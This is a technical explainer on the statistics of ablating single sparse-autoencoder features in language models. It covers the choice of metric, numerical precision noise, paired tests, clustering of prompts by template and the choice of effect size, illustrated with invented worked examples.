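# Small but consistent effects of ablating a single feature in a language model: statistical power, effect size and reporting

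## What is measured when one feature is ablated?

Feature ablation is an experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher removes one feature from a trained language model, runs the rest of the model as usual and records how the output changes. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers treat as one unit of representation, such as one that is active when the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher repeats the experiment over many prompts and averages the changes. For a single feature, the average is often tiny but can still be highly significant in a standard statistical test. The interpretation of such a result depends on what was averaged.

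### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

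Single coordinates of these vectors rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result like this:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the model's activation at one token position. Each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ, its decoder vector, and an activation fᵢ(x) on this input, which is never negative and is zero for most features. The constant b is an offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct.

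Ablating feature j on one prompt then takes five steps:

1. Run the model up to the layer where the SAE sits and take the activation x.
2. Pass x through the SAE to get the feature's activation, fⱼ(x).
3. Subtract fⱼ(x)·vⱼ from x, and leave everything else in x alone, including the error.
4. Run the remaining layers on the altered activation and compute the metric, the number of interest in the output.
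5. Compare it with the metric from a run without the subtraction.

The error matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. If the researcher passed on only the reconstruction, the output would change for two reasons at once, the missing feature and the missing error, and the second could easily be the larger. When Marks and colleagues dropped the errors of the residual-stream SAEs, they found that this severely disrupted the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, likewise add the error back so that inserting the SAE leaves the output unchanged. (They call the SAE's units "latents" and keep "feature" for the human concept that a latent may or may not match.)

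The layer and token position are also part of the effect's definition. Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, name the first letter of a word, and ablated features at the word's position. They point out that this method can't detect anything past about layer 18, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to the position where it gives its answer.

### What goes in the feature's place

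Subtracting the whole contribution is zero ablation. It is one case of a more general operation, which moves the feature's activation from fⱼ(x) to some chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − fⱼ(x))·vⱼ

Zero ablation sets c to 0, mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to the feature's value on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation. That argument is less convincing for SAE features, since zero is their inactive state. The choice still affects the result, because on a prompt where the feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing while mean ablation adds some of the feature. The replacement value can also disrupt the model itself, so a comparison with other ablations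 is needed.

Activation patching is closely related to ablation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and writes it into a run on a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising, also called resample ablation) tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. Copying from clean into corrupted (denoising) tests whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, but not those that respond to English text in general. Zero ablation uses no second prompt, so it removes everything the feature contributed, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

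### One small change, several metrics

The rest of this report uses an invented example. The prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", the correct next token is "are", the chosen wrong token is "is", and the feature is active on plural nouns. Without ablation, the logits are 20.00 for "are" and 16.50 for "is". The logit difference is the first minus the second, or 3.50. With the feature ablated, it is 3.48.

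That drop of 0.02 could have occurred because the logit of "are" fell or because the logit of "is" rose. The table shows both possibilities for the case where "are" starts with a probability of 60% among all tokens in the vocabulary and no other logit changes.

| Metric (invented example) | Before | "are" falls by 0.02 | "is" rises by 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of "are" | 20.00 | 19.98 | 20.00 |
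| Logit difference | 3.50 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Probability of "are" against "is" only | 97.07% | 97.01% | 97.01% |
| Probability of "are" among all tokens | 60.00% | 59.52% | 59.98% |
| Accuracy | correct | correct | correct |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.000004 |

The two-way probability, which ignores every token except "are" and "is", changes by about 0.06 percentage points. If the two tokens had started out equally likely, with a logit difference of zero, the same 0.02 change in logit difference would have moved the probability by 0.50 points, nearly nine times as far. This is because a given change in logit difference moves the probability most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda give a more extreme example, in which a component that adds 2 to a logit raises a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

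Accuracy measures only whether the model gets the answer right. In a choice between two tokens, reducing the correct token's lead by 0.02 can flip the answer only where that lead was smaller than 0.02, so on most prompts accuracy doesn't change. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after ablation. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new, weighted by the old probability. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether the model got better or worse. For small changes it shrinks with the square of the shift, which is why the figures in the last row are so small.

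The standard advice on choosing among these metrics comes from work on patching in 2023 and 2024. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence on several tasks. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that make the model worse at this. In one version of the experiment, measuring probability revealed only one of them. The corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the right name to 0.03 on average, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further. Measuring logit difference revealed both heads, and Zhang and Nanda recommended that metric.

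Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference the most where metrics disagree, partly because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so contributes roughly additively to the logit difference. They warn that the difference can change because of either logit, so the individual logits need checking too. This warning applies to the table above. They also suggest computing several metrics every time, since running the model takes most of the compute.

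Zhang and Nanda's experiments covered attention heads and whole layers, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later work on SAE features applied the same kind of metric to much smaller units. For the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues used the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the 25 others. They also tried subtracting only the highest wrong logit, which would detect a model switching confidently to one wrong answer, and the results had nearly the same shape. Later work has also measured numerical noise, which matters far more for a shift of 0.02 than for the large effects the older advice was written for.

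### The paired difference

The paired difference for each prompt is the metric with the feature ablated minus the metric without ablation. On the invented prompt it is 3.48 − 3.50 = −0.02. Marks and colleagues subtract in this order. Chanin and colleagues describe a negative effect as a drop in the metric, but their printed algorithm subtracts in the opposite order, so the sign of a published effect is worth checking.

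The experiment estimates the average paired difference over a population of prompts, and the researcher has to state which population. It could be sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, built from a specific list of nouns, or it could be English text in general. The same feature will usually have a different average in English text, if only because it is inactive in most sentences. The average also does not show how the effect is distributed across prompts. A feature that shifts the logit difference by −0.20 on a tenth of the prompts and does nothing on the rest has an average of −0.02, the same as a feature that shifts it by −0.02 on every prompt.

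The model's weights are fixed and a forward pass (one run from prompt to logits) is deterministic, so paired differences vary only because the prompts differ. The only random step is the selection of prompts. The statistics below therefore apply to other prompts from the same population, but not to other models or to another SAE trained on the same model.

### The numerical noise floor

The claim that chance plays no part needs a qualification, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of processor, the number of prompts it handles together (the batch size) and the low-level program (kernel) that does the adding. Many models run in bfloat16,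 a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format float32.

The resulting noise is large compared with the invented shift of 0.02. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), which tested Qwen3-4B in bfloat16, the answer logits could change only in steps of 0.125. Processing questions eight at a time instead of one at a time changed the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports changes of a similar size when a prompt is run alone instead of in a batch of 50. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28, and the model's top token changed on 1.0% of prompts. If the invented shift came from the logit of "are", bfloat16 would erase it, because 19.98 rounds to 20.00.

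In float32 the problem nearly disappears. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size and compared activations at the end of the prompt. In bfloat16, the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, changed by about 1%. In float32, at least 99.9% of the vectors for these models were identical to the last bit, and those for a third model, Gemma-3-4B, differed by less than one part in a million. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured step sizes consistent with this. The smallest possible change in a logit is 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, another 16-bit format, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than in float32, so a bfloat16 step of 0.125 corresponds to a float32 step of about 0.000002.

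Sources differ on whether batch size causes the noise. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) found that batch size barely mattered when the kernels stayed the same, and that changing kernels produced the noise. The findings are probably compatible, since changing the batch size often changes the order of addition. Repeated runs with unchanged settings all gave identical results.

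Rounding still affects an ablation experiment when both runs use identical settings, because the ablated run puts slightly different numbers through the same sums, and these round differently. Khatri found that the noise from batch size had no systematic direction, which suggests that some of it would cancel in an average over many prompts, but he measured activations and probes (small classifiers that take activations as input), not ablation effects. Computing in float32 is safer for a shift of a few hundredths. A quick check is to run the unablated model twice with different batch sizes and average the gap between the runs as if it were an ablation effect. The experiment cannot resolve an effect smaller than that average.

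### Mean, spread and uncertainty

Suppose the invented experiment has covered four prompts so far, in float32.

| Prompt (invented) | Without ablation | With ablation | Paired difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The keys to the cabinet | 3.50 | 3.48 | −0.02 |
| The labels on the bottle | 1.20 | 1.22 | +0.02 |
| The doors of the house | 5.10 | 5.05 | −0.05 |
| The roads near the village | 4.20 | 4.17 | −0.03 |
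| Average | 3.50 | 3.48 | −0.02 |

The mean is the ordinary average of the paired differences, −0.02.

The standard deviation describes how far individual prompts typically lie from that mean. It is calculated by squaring each prompt's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of prompts minus one, and taking the square root. Here it is 0.0294, which is larger than the mean.

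The standard error estimates how much the mean would typically vary across repeated samples of four prompts. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so here it is 0.0294 / 2 = 0.0147. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent.

The t-statistic is the mean divided by the standard error, −0.02 / 0.0147 = −1.36, so the observed mean is 1.36 standard errors below zero.

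The p-value is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true average in the population were exactly zero and the differences roughly followed a bell curve. It is not the probability that the feature has no effect. For this sample of four, p is about 0.27, well above the customary threshold of 0.05.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true average in 95% of samples. For the four invented prompts, the interval runs from −0.067 to +0.027, which is consistent with a drop three times as large as the one observed, no change, or a small rise.

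## Why can a tiny effect give a very large t-statistic?

We could not tell from four prompts whether removing the invented feature changes the logit difference. With 1,000 prompts and the same average effect, the same test gives a t-statistic of about 12.6. This is mostly because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of prompts when the average effect and the spread across prompts stay the same.

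### How t depends on the number of prompts

With the standard error written out, where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of prompts, the t-statistic is:

t = mean / (SD / √n) = (mean / SD) · √n = d_z · √n

The effect size d_z is the mean change divided by the SD of the change across prompts, so it does not show how large the change is in logits. For the four invented prompts, d_z was −0.02 / 0.0294 = −0.68, and multiplying by √4 gives the t of −1.36 found earlier.

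Suppose the invented experiment now covers 1,000 prompts. Without ablation, the logit difference averages 3.50, with an SD of 1.20 across prompts. Ablation lowers it by 0.020 on average, and the drops have an SD of 0.050. (Writing the change as a drop makes the mean and t positive.) Then d_z is 0.020 / 0.050 = 0.4, and t is 0.4 × √1,000, or about 12.6. The p-value is below 10⁻³³.

In the next table, the mean and SD stay fixed and only the number of prompts changes. We assume for now that all prompts are independent.

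| Prompts (invented example) | Mean drop | t | p | 95% confidence interval for the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.06 | −0.001 to 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 0.010 to 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 12.6 | below 10⁻³³ | 0.017 to 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 40.0 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.019 to 0.021 |

Extra prompts narrow the interval around 0.020, which is useful. They also lower p by hundreds of orders of magnitude, even though the feature's effect is the same in the first and last rows.

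The t-statistic has no units either. If every drop were 100 times smaller, the mean would be 0.0002 and the SD 0.0005, but t would still be 12.6. If an ablation lowered the metric by exactly 0.0002 on every prompt, the SD would be zero and t would be infinite.

### What pairing removes

The baseline SD of 1.20 is 60 times the mean drop of 0.020. Suppose a researcher ignored the pairing and compared the 1,000 ablated scores with the 1,000 original scores as if they came from different prompts. If the ablated scores also have an SD of 1.20, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(1.20²/1,000 + 1.20²/1,000) = 0.054. The t-statistic is then 0.020 / 0.054, or about 0.4, and the p-value is about 0.7. This test misses the effect because its standard error includes the variation between prompts.

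Pairing removes that variation by subtracting each prompt's own baseline. Write mᵢ for the metric on prompt i without ablation and dᵢ for the change that ablation causes. The ablated score is mᵢ + dᵢ, and the paired difference is (mᵢ + dᵢ) − mᵢ = dᵢ. Whatever makes one prompt easier than another is part of mᵢ and cancels. In terms of the two sets of scores, the variance (the SD squared) of the paired difference is:

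SD(difference)² = SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 · r · SD₁ · SD₂

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the SDs with and without ablation and r is the correlation between the two scores across prompts. With both SDs at 1.20, an SD of 0.050 for the differences requires a correlation of 0.9991. Pairing cuts the variance from 2.88 to 0.0025, a factor of 1,152, so an unpaired experiment would need about 1.15 million prompts in each condition to reach the same t.

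Pairing helps much less when comparing two different models, because they overlap only partly in which questions are hard for them, whereas removing one feature from a model barely changes which questions are hard for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparisons between models and considers two whose scores correlate at 0.5. His formula implies that pairing halves the variance, though his worked example gives a third, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.

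A second reason for the small SD is the lack of measurement noise. A person who takes the same test twice gives slightly different answers, which limits how small the SD of the differences can be in a human experiment. Sampled answers from a language model have similar noise, but Miller points out that scoring the next-token probabilities directly eliminates it. A logit difference also avoids this noise, apart from rounding. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that when models are used as experimental subjects, their responses often vary less than people's, which can inflate both statistical power and effect sizes.

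The paired test is still valid. Each prompt has its own baseline, and ignoring it makes the answer worse rather than more cautious. But the test's precision comes from comparing a model with a near-copy of itself, so a very large t is ordinary in this kind of experiment.

### How much causal effects vary between prompts

A d_z of 0.4 is modest compared with published measurements on larger components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied edges, the connections that carry information from one component of a model to another. They patched each edge on each input for two tasks in GPT-2 small and measured the exact effect on the output. The SD of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, which corresponds to a d_z of about 2.

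They treat this as high variability, which is correct for predicting what an edge does on the next input. Their ratio, SD divided by the size of the mean, is the inverse of d_z in absolute value. A ratio of 0.5 means an absolute d_z of 2, so 100 independent inputs would give a t of 20. The invented feature has a ratio of 2.5, which makes it five times as variable relative to its mean, and it still gives a t of 12.6 with 1,000 prompts. An effect can therefore vary widely from one input to the next and still be highly significant on average.

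Some of the variation in published scores comes from how they are calculated. Patching every edge takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients (the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes). In the same experiments, the basic version of this method often gave an SD larger than the mean. The spread of these estimates includes both real differences between inputs and approximation error.

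Méloux and colleagues then tested how much the circuit, the small set of edges that matter most for the task, changes when the data change. They used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing inputs at random from the existing dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size. They made 100 such datasets and searched for the circuit again in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. The average overlap was 0.56, and it ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 depending on the model and task. Newly generated datasets gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. Sampling noise alone does not easily explain why the bootstrap overlap is lower, because fresh datasets of the same size should differ from one another about as much as bootstrap datasets do.

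The overlap can be low even if the average effects were not close to zero. A circuit includes only the edges whose scores clear a cut-off, so small errors in scores near the cut-off can change which edges are included. An experiment on one feature chosen in advance has no cut-off, and its bootstrap only recalculates one mean. If it uses zero ablation, it also avoids another source of variation in the edge scores, the choice of a corrupted prompt for each input.

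### Why the average effect is almost never exactly zero

The p-value of 10⁻³³ is calculated by assuming that the true average effect is exactly zero. Even before the experiment, that assumption is almost certainly false for an active feature in a language model.

For a small ablation, the change in the metric is approximately −f·(g·v), where f is the feature's activation, v is its direction, and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the metric changes with each coordinate of the residual stream. The product g·v is zero only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, and in a space that large a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. This makes the effect small but not zero. The gradient also differs from prompt to prompt, so an average of exactly zero would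 normally require positive and negative changes to cancel exactly.

In some cases, an ablation has exactly zero effect. Zero ablation does nothing if the feature is inactive on every prompt. In a model where each token can use information only from earlier ones, changing a later position cannot affect the output at an earlier one. Rounding can also erase a change completely. Otherwise, the average effect can take any value on a continuous scale, so there is no reason to expect it to be exactly zero.

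Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They ablated features associated with a single word and, for comparison, control features with no such association. In five of their seven main combinations of model and SAE family, the median change in the word's logit from ablating a control was between −0.00006 and −0.0012. In the other two, the median was zero to five decimal places. A negative median means that at least half of the controls had some effect, although rounding error may account for part of changes this small.

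If the true mean differs from zero, t grows with √n, so enough prompts will make p arbitrarily small. A feature with a d_z of 0.1 needs about 400 independent prompts to reach a t of 2, and one with a d_z of 0.01 needs about 40,000. Because researchers can easily run thousands of prompts, p mostly reflects how many they ran.

Treating the zero in the null hypothesis as "too small to matter" is reasonable when the standard error is larger than any trivial effect. In the invented experiment, the standard error is 0.0016, so any average drop above about 0.003 counts as significant. The test therefore separates trivial effects from important ones only if a drop of 0.003 is already important. Under the test's assumptions, a significant result does establish the direction of the average effect, which here is a drop.

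### A significant change of 0.006

The main experiment by Cho and colleagues shows how little we can learn about an effect's size from its statistical significance. They call a feature single-token if it is active on one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "follow" and "followed". For each such feature, they ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through the model, zero-ablated the feature wherever it was active, and averaged the change in its token's logit. They dropped features with fewer than five active positions and matched each remaining feature with five controls from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of its own.

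They then tested each layer separately with a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test. This test ranks all the changes from the largest drop to the largest rise and checks whether the single-token features tend to be nearer the largest drop than the controls are. After a correction for running many tests, 178 of the 208 layer tests were significant.

In Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, 24 of 25 layers passed the significance test. The mean change in the logit was only −0.006 across the first quarter of those layers and −0.182 across the last quarter. Some of the earliest layers passed narrowly, with an uncorrected p of 0.028 at layer 0 and 0.040 at layer 3, but by layer 9, p was 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, all 42 layers passed, although their mean changes varied about a hundredfold, from −0.006 at layer 8 to −0.616 at layer 39.

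This was a rank test across features, not a paired t-test across prompts, so the formula t = d_z · √n does not apply directly. Each observation was a feature, and the BatchTopK case had between 64 and 322 single-token features per layer. More text would make each feature's average more precise without adding observations. The features also had to have larger effects than their controls, which is a stricter requirement than differing from zero. But the test uses only the order of the changes, not the distances between them, so p would be the same if every change in a layer were 1,000 times larger or smaller.

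### How many observations are independent?

The n in the formula is the number of independent prompts. Running every invented prompt twice and counting both runs would double n to 2,000 and raise t from 12.6 to 17.9, although the second run would only reproduce the first. Prompts that closely resemble one another also inflate t, but to a lesser degree.

Suppose the 1,000 invented prompts come from 20 templates, with 50 prompts each. "The keys to the cabinet" comes from the template "The [plural noun] to the [singular noun]", and "The labels on the bottle" comes from a different one. If the feature matters more in some sentence patterns than in others, the drops within a template will be similar. Suppose their correlation is 0.3, so 30% of the variance in the drops is between templates and 70% is within them.

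The variance of a sum of m independent values, each with variance SD², is m · SD². If every pair of values has correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρ · SD². The total is m · SD² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and the variance of the average grows by the same factor:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7

The standard error grows by a factor of about 4.0, the square root of this, from 0.0016 to 0.0063, so the t-statistic falls from 12.6 to 3.2. The 1,000 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as 64 independent prompts would.

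An easier way to get the same answer is to average the drops within each template and run an ordinary t-test on the 20 averages. Their SD is 0.028, so the standard error is again 0.028 / √20 = 0.0063. With 20 values the test has 19 degrees of freedom (the number of values minus one), so a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 0.007 to 0.033. The mean drop is still 0.020 and still significant (p ≈ 0.005), but the interval is four times as wide as before.

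How the researcher divides 1,000 prompts among templates matters a great deal:

| 1,000 prompts (invented example) | Design effect | Standard error | t | 95% confidence interval for the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 templates, 1 prompt each | 1 | 0.0016 | 12.6 | 0.017 to 0.023 |
| 200 templates, 5 prompts each | 2.2 | 0.0023 | 8.5 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| 20 templates, 50 prompts each | 15.7 | 0.0063 | 3.2 | 0.007 to 0.033 |
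| 5 templates, 200 prompts each | 60.7 | 0.0123 | 1.6 | −0.014 to 0.054 |

Even an unlimited number of prompts for each of the existing 20 templates would raise t only from 3.2 to 3.3, because the variation between templates would remain. The more prompts each template has, the more a small correlation between them matters. With 50 prompts per template, a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance of the mean.

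A researcher doesn't need to estimate the correlation separately. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, and gives a version for paired differences:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over templates of ( Σ over prompts in the template of (dᵢ − mean) )² )

The inner sum adds the deviations of a template's prompts from the overall mean. These largely cancel if the prompts are independent, but if the prompts deviate in the same direction, the sum is large, and its square increases the standard error.

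The correction can be large. Using Anthropic models, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three standard tests. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The design effects are the squares of these ratios, about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. These are standard errors of one model's scores, not of ablation effects. Pairing may cancel much of what a group of prompts has in common, so the within-template correlation has to be estimated from the paired differences.

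Unadjusted standard errors are apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Understating the standard error by that much makes t between 1.7 and 2.5 times too large.

The paper's remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which works like the bootstrap described above but draws whole groups. For the invented experiment, the researcher would draw 20 templates with replacement from the 20, keep all 50 prompts of each template drawn, and calculate the mean drop. After a few thousand repetitions, the SD of these means estimates the standard error. A bootstrap that drew individual prompts would ignore the grouping and give a standard error of 0.0016, which is too small.

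Twenty groups is few for any of these methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that error bars based on the bell-curve approximation understate uncertainty when a language-model evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points, and the 20 templates are effectively 20 data points. Using 2.09 instead of 1.96 corrects part of this. With 20 equal groups, the basic clustered formula and the cluster bootstrap also give standard errors about 2.5% too small, which is minor compared with the fourfold error from ignoring the templates.

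### Token positions and recurring words

Researchers often ablate a feature throughout ordinary text instead of on short constructed prompts, so each token position can provide a measurement. The 4,096 passages that Cho and colleagues used contain 524,288 positions. If someone measured an effect at every position and treated the measurements as independent, a d_z of only 0.01 would give a t of 7.2.

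Positions in the same passage are not independent, because they share a topic and style and because removing a feature at one position can change the model's output at later ones. The natural way to group positions is by passage, or by document if several passages come from the same one. Cho and colleagues avoided counting each position as a separate observation by averaging over positions and using one value per feature.

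Their comparison of SAE families raises a similar question about independence. They matched features from two families by token and layer, which gave 627 pairs. The 474 pairs from Gemma-2-2B involve only 157 tokens, because the same token can recur in several layers. Ablating the BatchTopK features had more effect than ablating their matches, both on later layers (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸) and on the token's rank in the model's output (p = 0.004). If the pairs for one token were near-copies of each other, the design effect would be three or more. The difference in later layers would probably still be significant, but the difference in rank might not be.

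Words can also recur across templates. Suppose the researcher fills all 20 templates with the same 50 pairs of nouns. Each prompt then belongs to two groups, its template and its noun pair, which statisticians call crossed factors. Clustering by template alone ignores any similarity among prompts that share a noun pair, such as those about keys and cabinets.

In 1973, Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology experiments on language that treated the participants as a random sample but the words as fixed. A significant result from such an experiment applied to new participants reading the same words, but the published conclusions were about language in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored variation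 among either participants or words gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

The usual solution today is a mixed model with crossed random effects. For the paired difference d on template t with noun pair k, it has the form:

d(t, k) = μ + a(t) + b(k) + e(t, k)

Here μ is the average effect, a(t) and b(k) are how much a template and a noun pair depart from it, and e is the remainder. The variance of the mean is Var(a)/20 + Var(b)/50 + Var(e)/1,000. If noun pairs account for 20% of the variance in the invented drops, on top of the 30% for templates, the standard error rises from 0.0063 to 0.0070 and t falls from 3.2 to 2.9. Templates still contribute most of the variance of the mean because there are only 20 of them.

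The random effects this model needs depend on whether it is fitted to raw logit differences or paired differences. If it is fitted to raw logit differences from both conditions, a random intercept gives each template its own baseline, but the model still assumes that ablation has the same effect in every template. That assumption caused the original problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore suggests random slopes, which allow the effect to vary between groups. With paired differences, the baselines have already cancelled, so a random intercept is enough to let the effect vary between templates.

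### What the result generalises to

Clustering by template is correct if the claim concerns templates outside the experiment. If a researcher only wants to know what would happen with other nouns in these same 20 templates, differences between templates no longer add uncertainty. The standard error then depends only on the variance within templates, which is 70% of the total, and t becomes 15.1, higher than in the original calculation.

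| What the claim extends to (invented example) | Standard error | t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New nouns in the same 20 templates | 0.0013 | 15.1 |
| New templates of the same kind | 0.0063 | 3.2 |
| Other SAEs trained on the same model | no estimate from one SAE | none |
| Other models | no estimate from one model | none |

Even the second row depends on how the researcher obtained the templates. Twenty templates that one person made up are not a random sample of English, so the interval applies only to other templates that person might have written in the same way.

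More prompts cannot fill in the last two rows, because the experiment contains only one SAE and one model. Cho and colleagues found large differences at both levels. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for the token "al" lowered its logit by 0.38 with an SAE from the GemmaScope family and by 2.72 with one from the BatchTopK family. Training settings also mattered within one type of SAE, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once. In layer 1 of the same model, the mean change was −0.152 with 25 active features and −0.036 with 100. These SAEs had different training recipes, so the figures do not show how much the effect would change if a researcher repeated the same recipe from a different random start.

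The results also differed between models. With GemmaScope SAEs, all 26 layers passed the rank test in Gemma-2-2B, but only 9 of 26 passed in Gemma-3-1B.

To generalise over SAEs or models, an experiment has to include several of them and treat each as one observation at that level. Some studies of causal interventions already do this for other factors. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) treats the training and evaluation sets as random effects. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does the same for the training language, the evaluation language and the model. The second paper also tried to let the effects of interest vary between these groups, but its statistical model did not converge until it was reduced to random intercepts. An ablation study with three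 SAEs would have only two degrees of freedom for any claim about SAEs in general, however many prompts it used.

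## Which effect size shows how large and how consistent the change is?

The t-statistic for the invented experiment is 12.6 if the 1,000 prompts are independent and 3.2 if they come from 20 templates. Neither number gives the size of the drop. An effect size does, but there are several to choose from, and they give very different impressions of the same data.

| Effect size (invented example) | Calculation | Value |
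| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw change | mean drop | 0.020 logits |
| d_z | mean drop / SD of the drops = 0.020 / 0.050 | 0.40 |
| Change in baseline SDs | mean drop / SD without ablation = 0.020 / 1.20 | 0.017 |
| Share of the baseline | mean drop / mean without ablation = 0.020 / 3.50 | 0.6% |
| Flipped answers | prompts on which the preferred token changes | about 0.2 expected per 1,000 |

### Raw changes, percentages and flipped answers

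A given raw change in logit difference always scales the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by the same factor, whatever the baseline. The logit difference is the logarithm of that ratio, so lowering it by 0.020 multiplies the ratio by e^(−0.020), or 0.980, which is a 2% fall. If "are" was 33.1 times as likely as "is", it becomes 32.5 times as likely.

Dividing by the baseline SD gives a unitless number, which helps when comparing metrics on different scales. But the baseline SD depends on which prompts the researcher chose. If all the prompts were about equally easy, the SD might be 0.30 instead of 1.20, and the same drop would be 0.067 baseline SDs, four times as many as before.

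The share of the baseline is easy to understand, and it makes some sense for a logit difference, because zero means that the model gives the two tokens equal probability. But it has a similar weakness. If the average baseline were 0.50 instead of 3.50, a drop of 0.020 would be 4%. Percentages for single prompts are worse. On a prompt where "are" leads by only 0.05, the same drop is 40%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average of percentages. Dividing the mean drop by the mean baseline avoids this.

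Flipped answers are rare here. If the baseline logit differences follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.20, only about 1 prompt in 10,000 has a difference between 0 and 0.020. Since the drops vary, roughly 1.5 prompts in 10,000 would go from right to wrong and 0.5 from wrong to right. With 1,000 prompts, the most likely number of flips is zero. Any flips are worth counting separately in each direction, because the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts.

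### Why d_z is so much larger than the others

If the two conditions have the same SD, d_z follows from the change in baseline SDs and the correlation r between the scores with and without ablation:

d_z = (mean drop / baseline SD) / √(2(1 − r))

The next table keeps the invented mean drop at 0.020 and the baseline SD at 1.20, and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation r (invented example) | SD of the drops | d_z |
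| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.9991 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| 0.9999 | 0.017 | 1.18 |

The average drop is the same in every row, yet d_z grows a hundredfold, simply because pairing works better.

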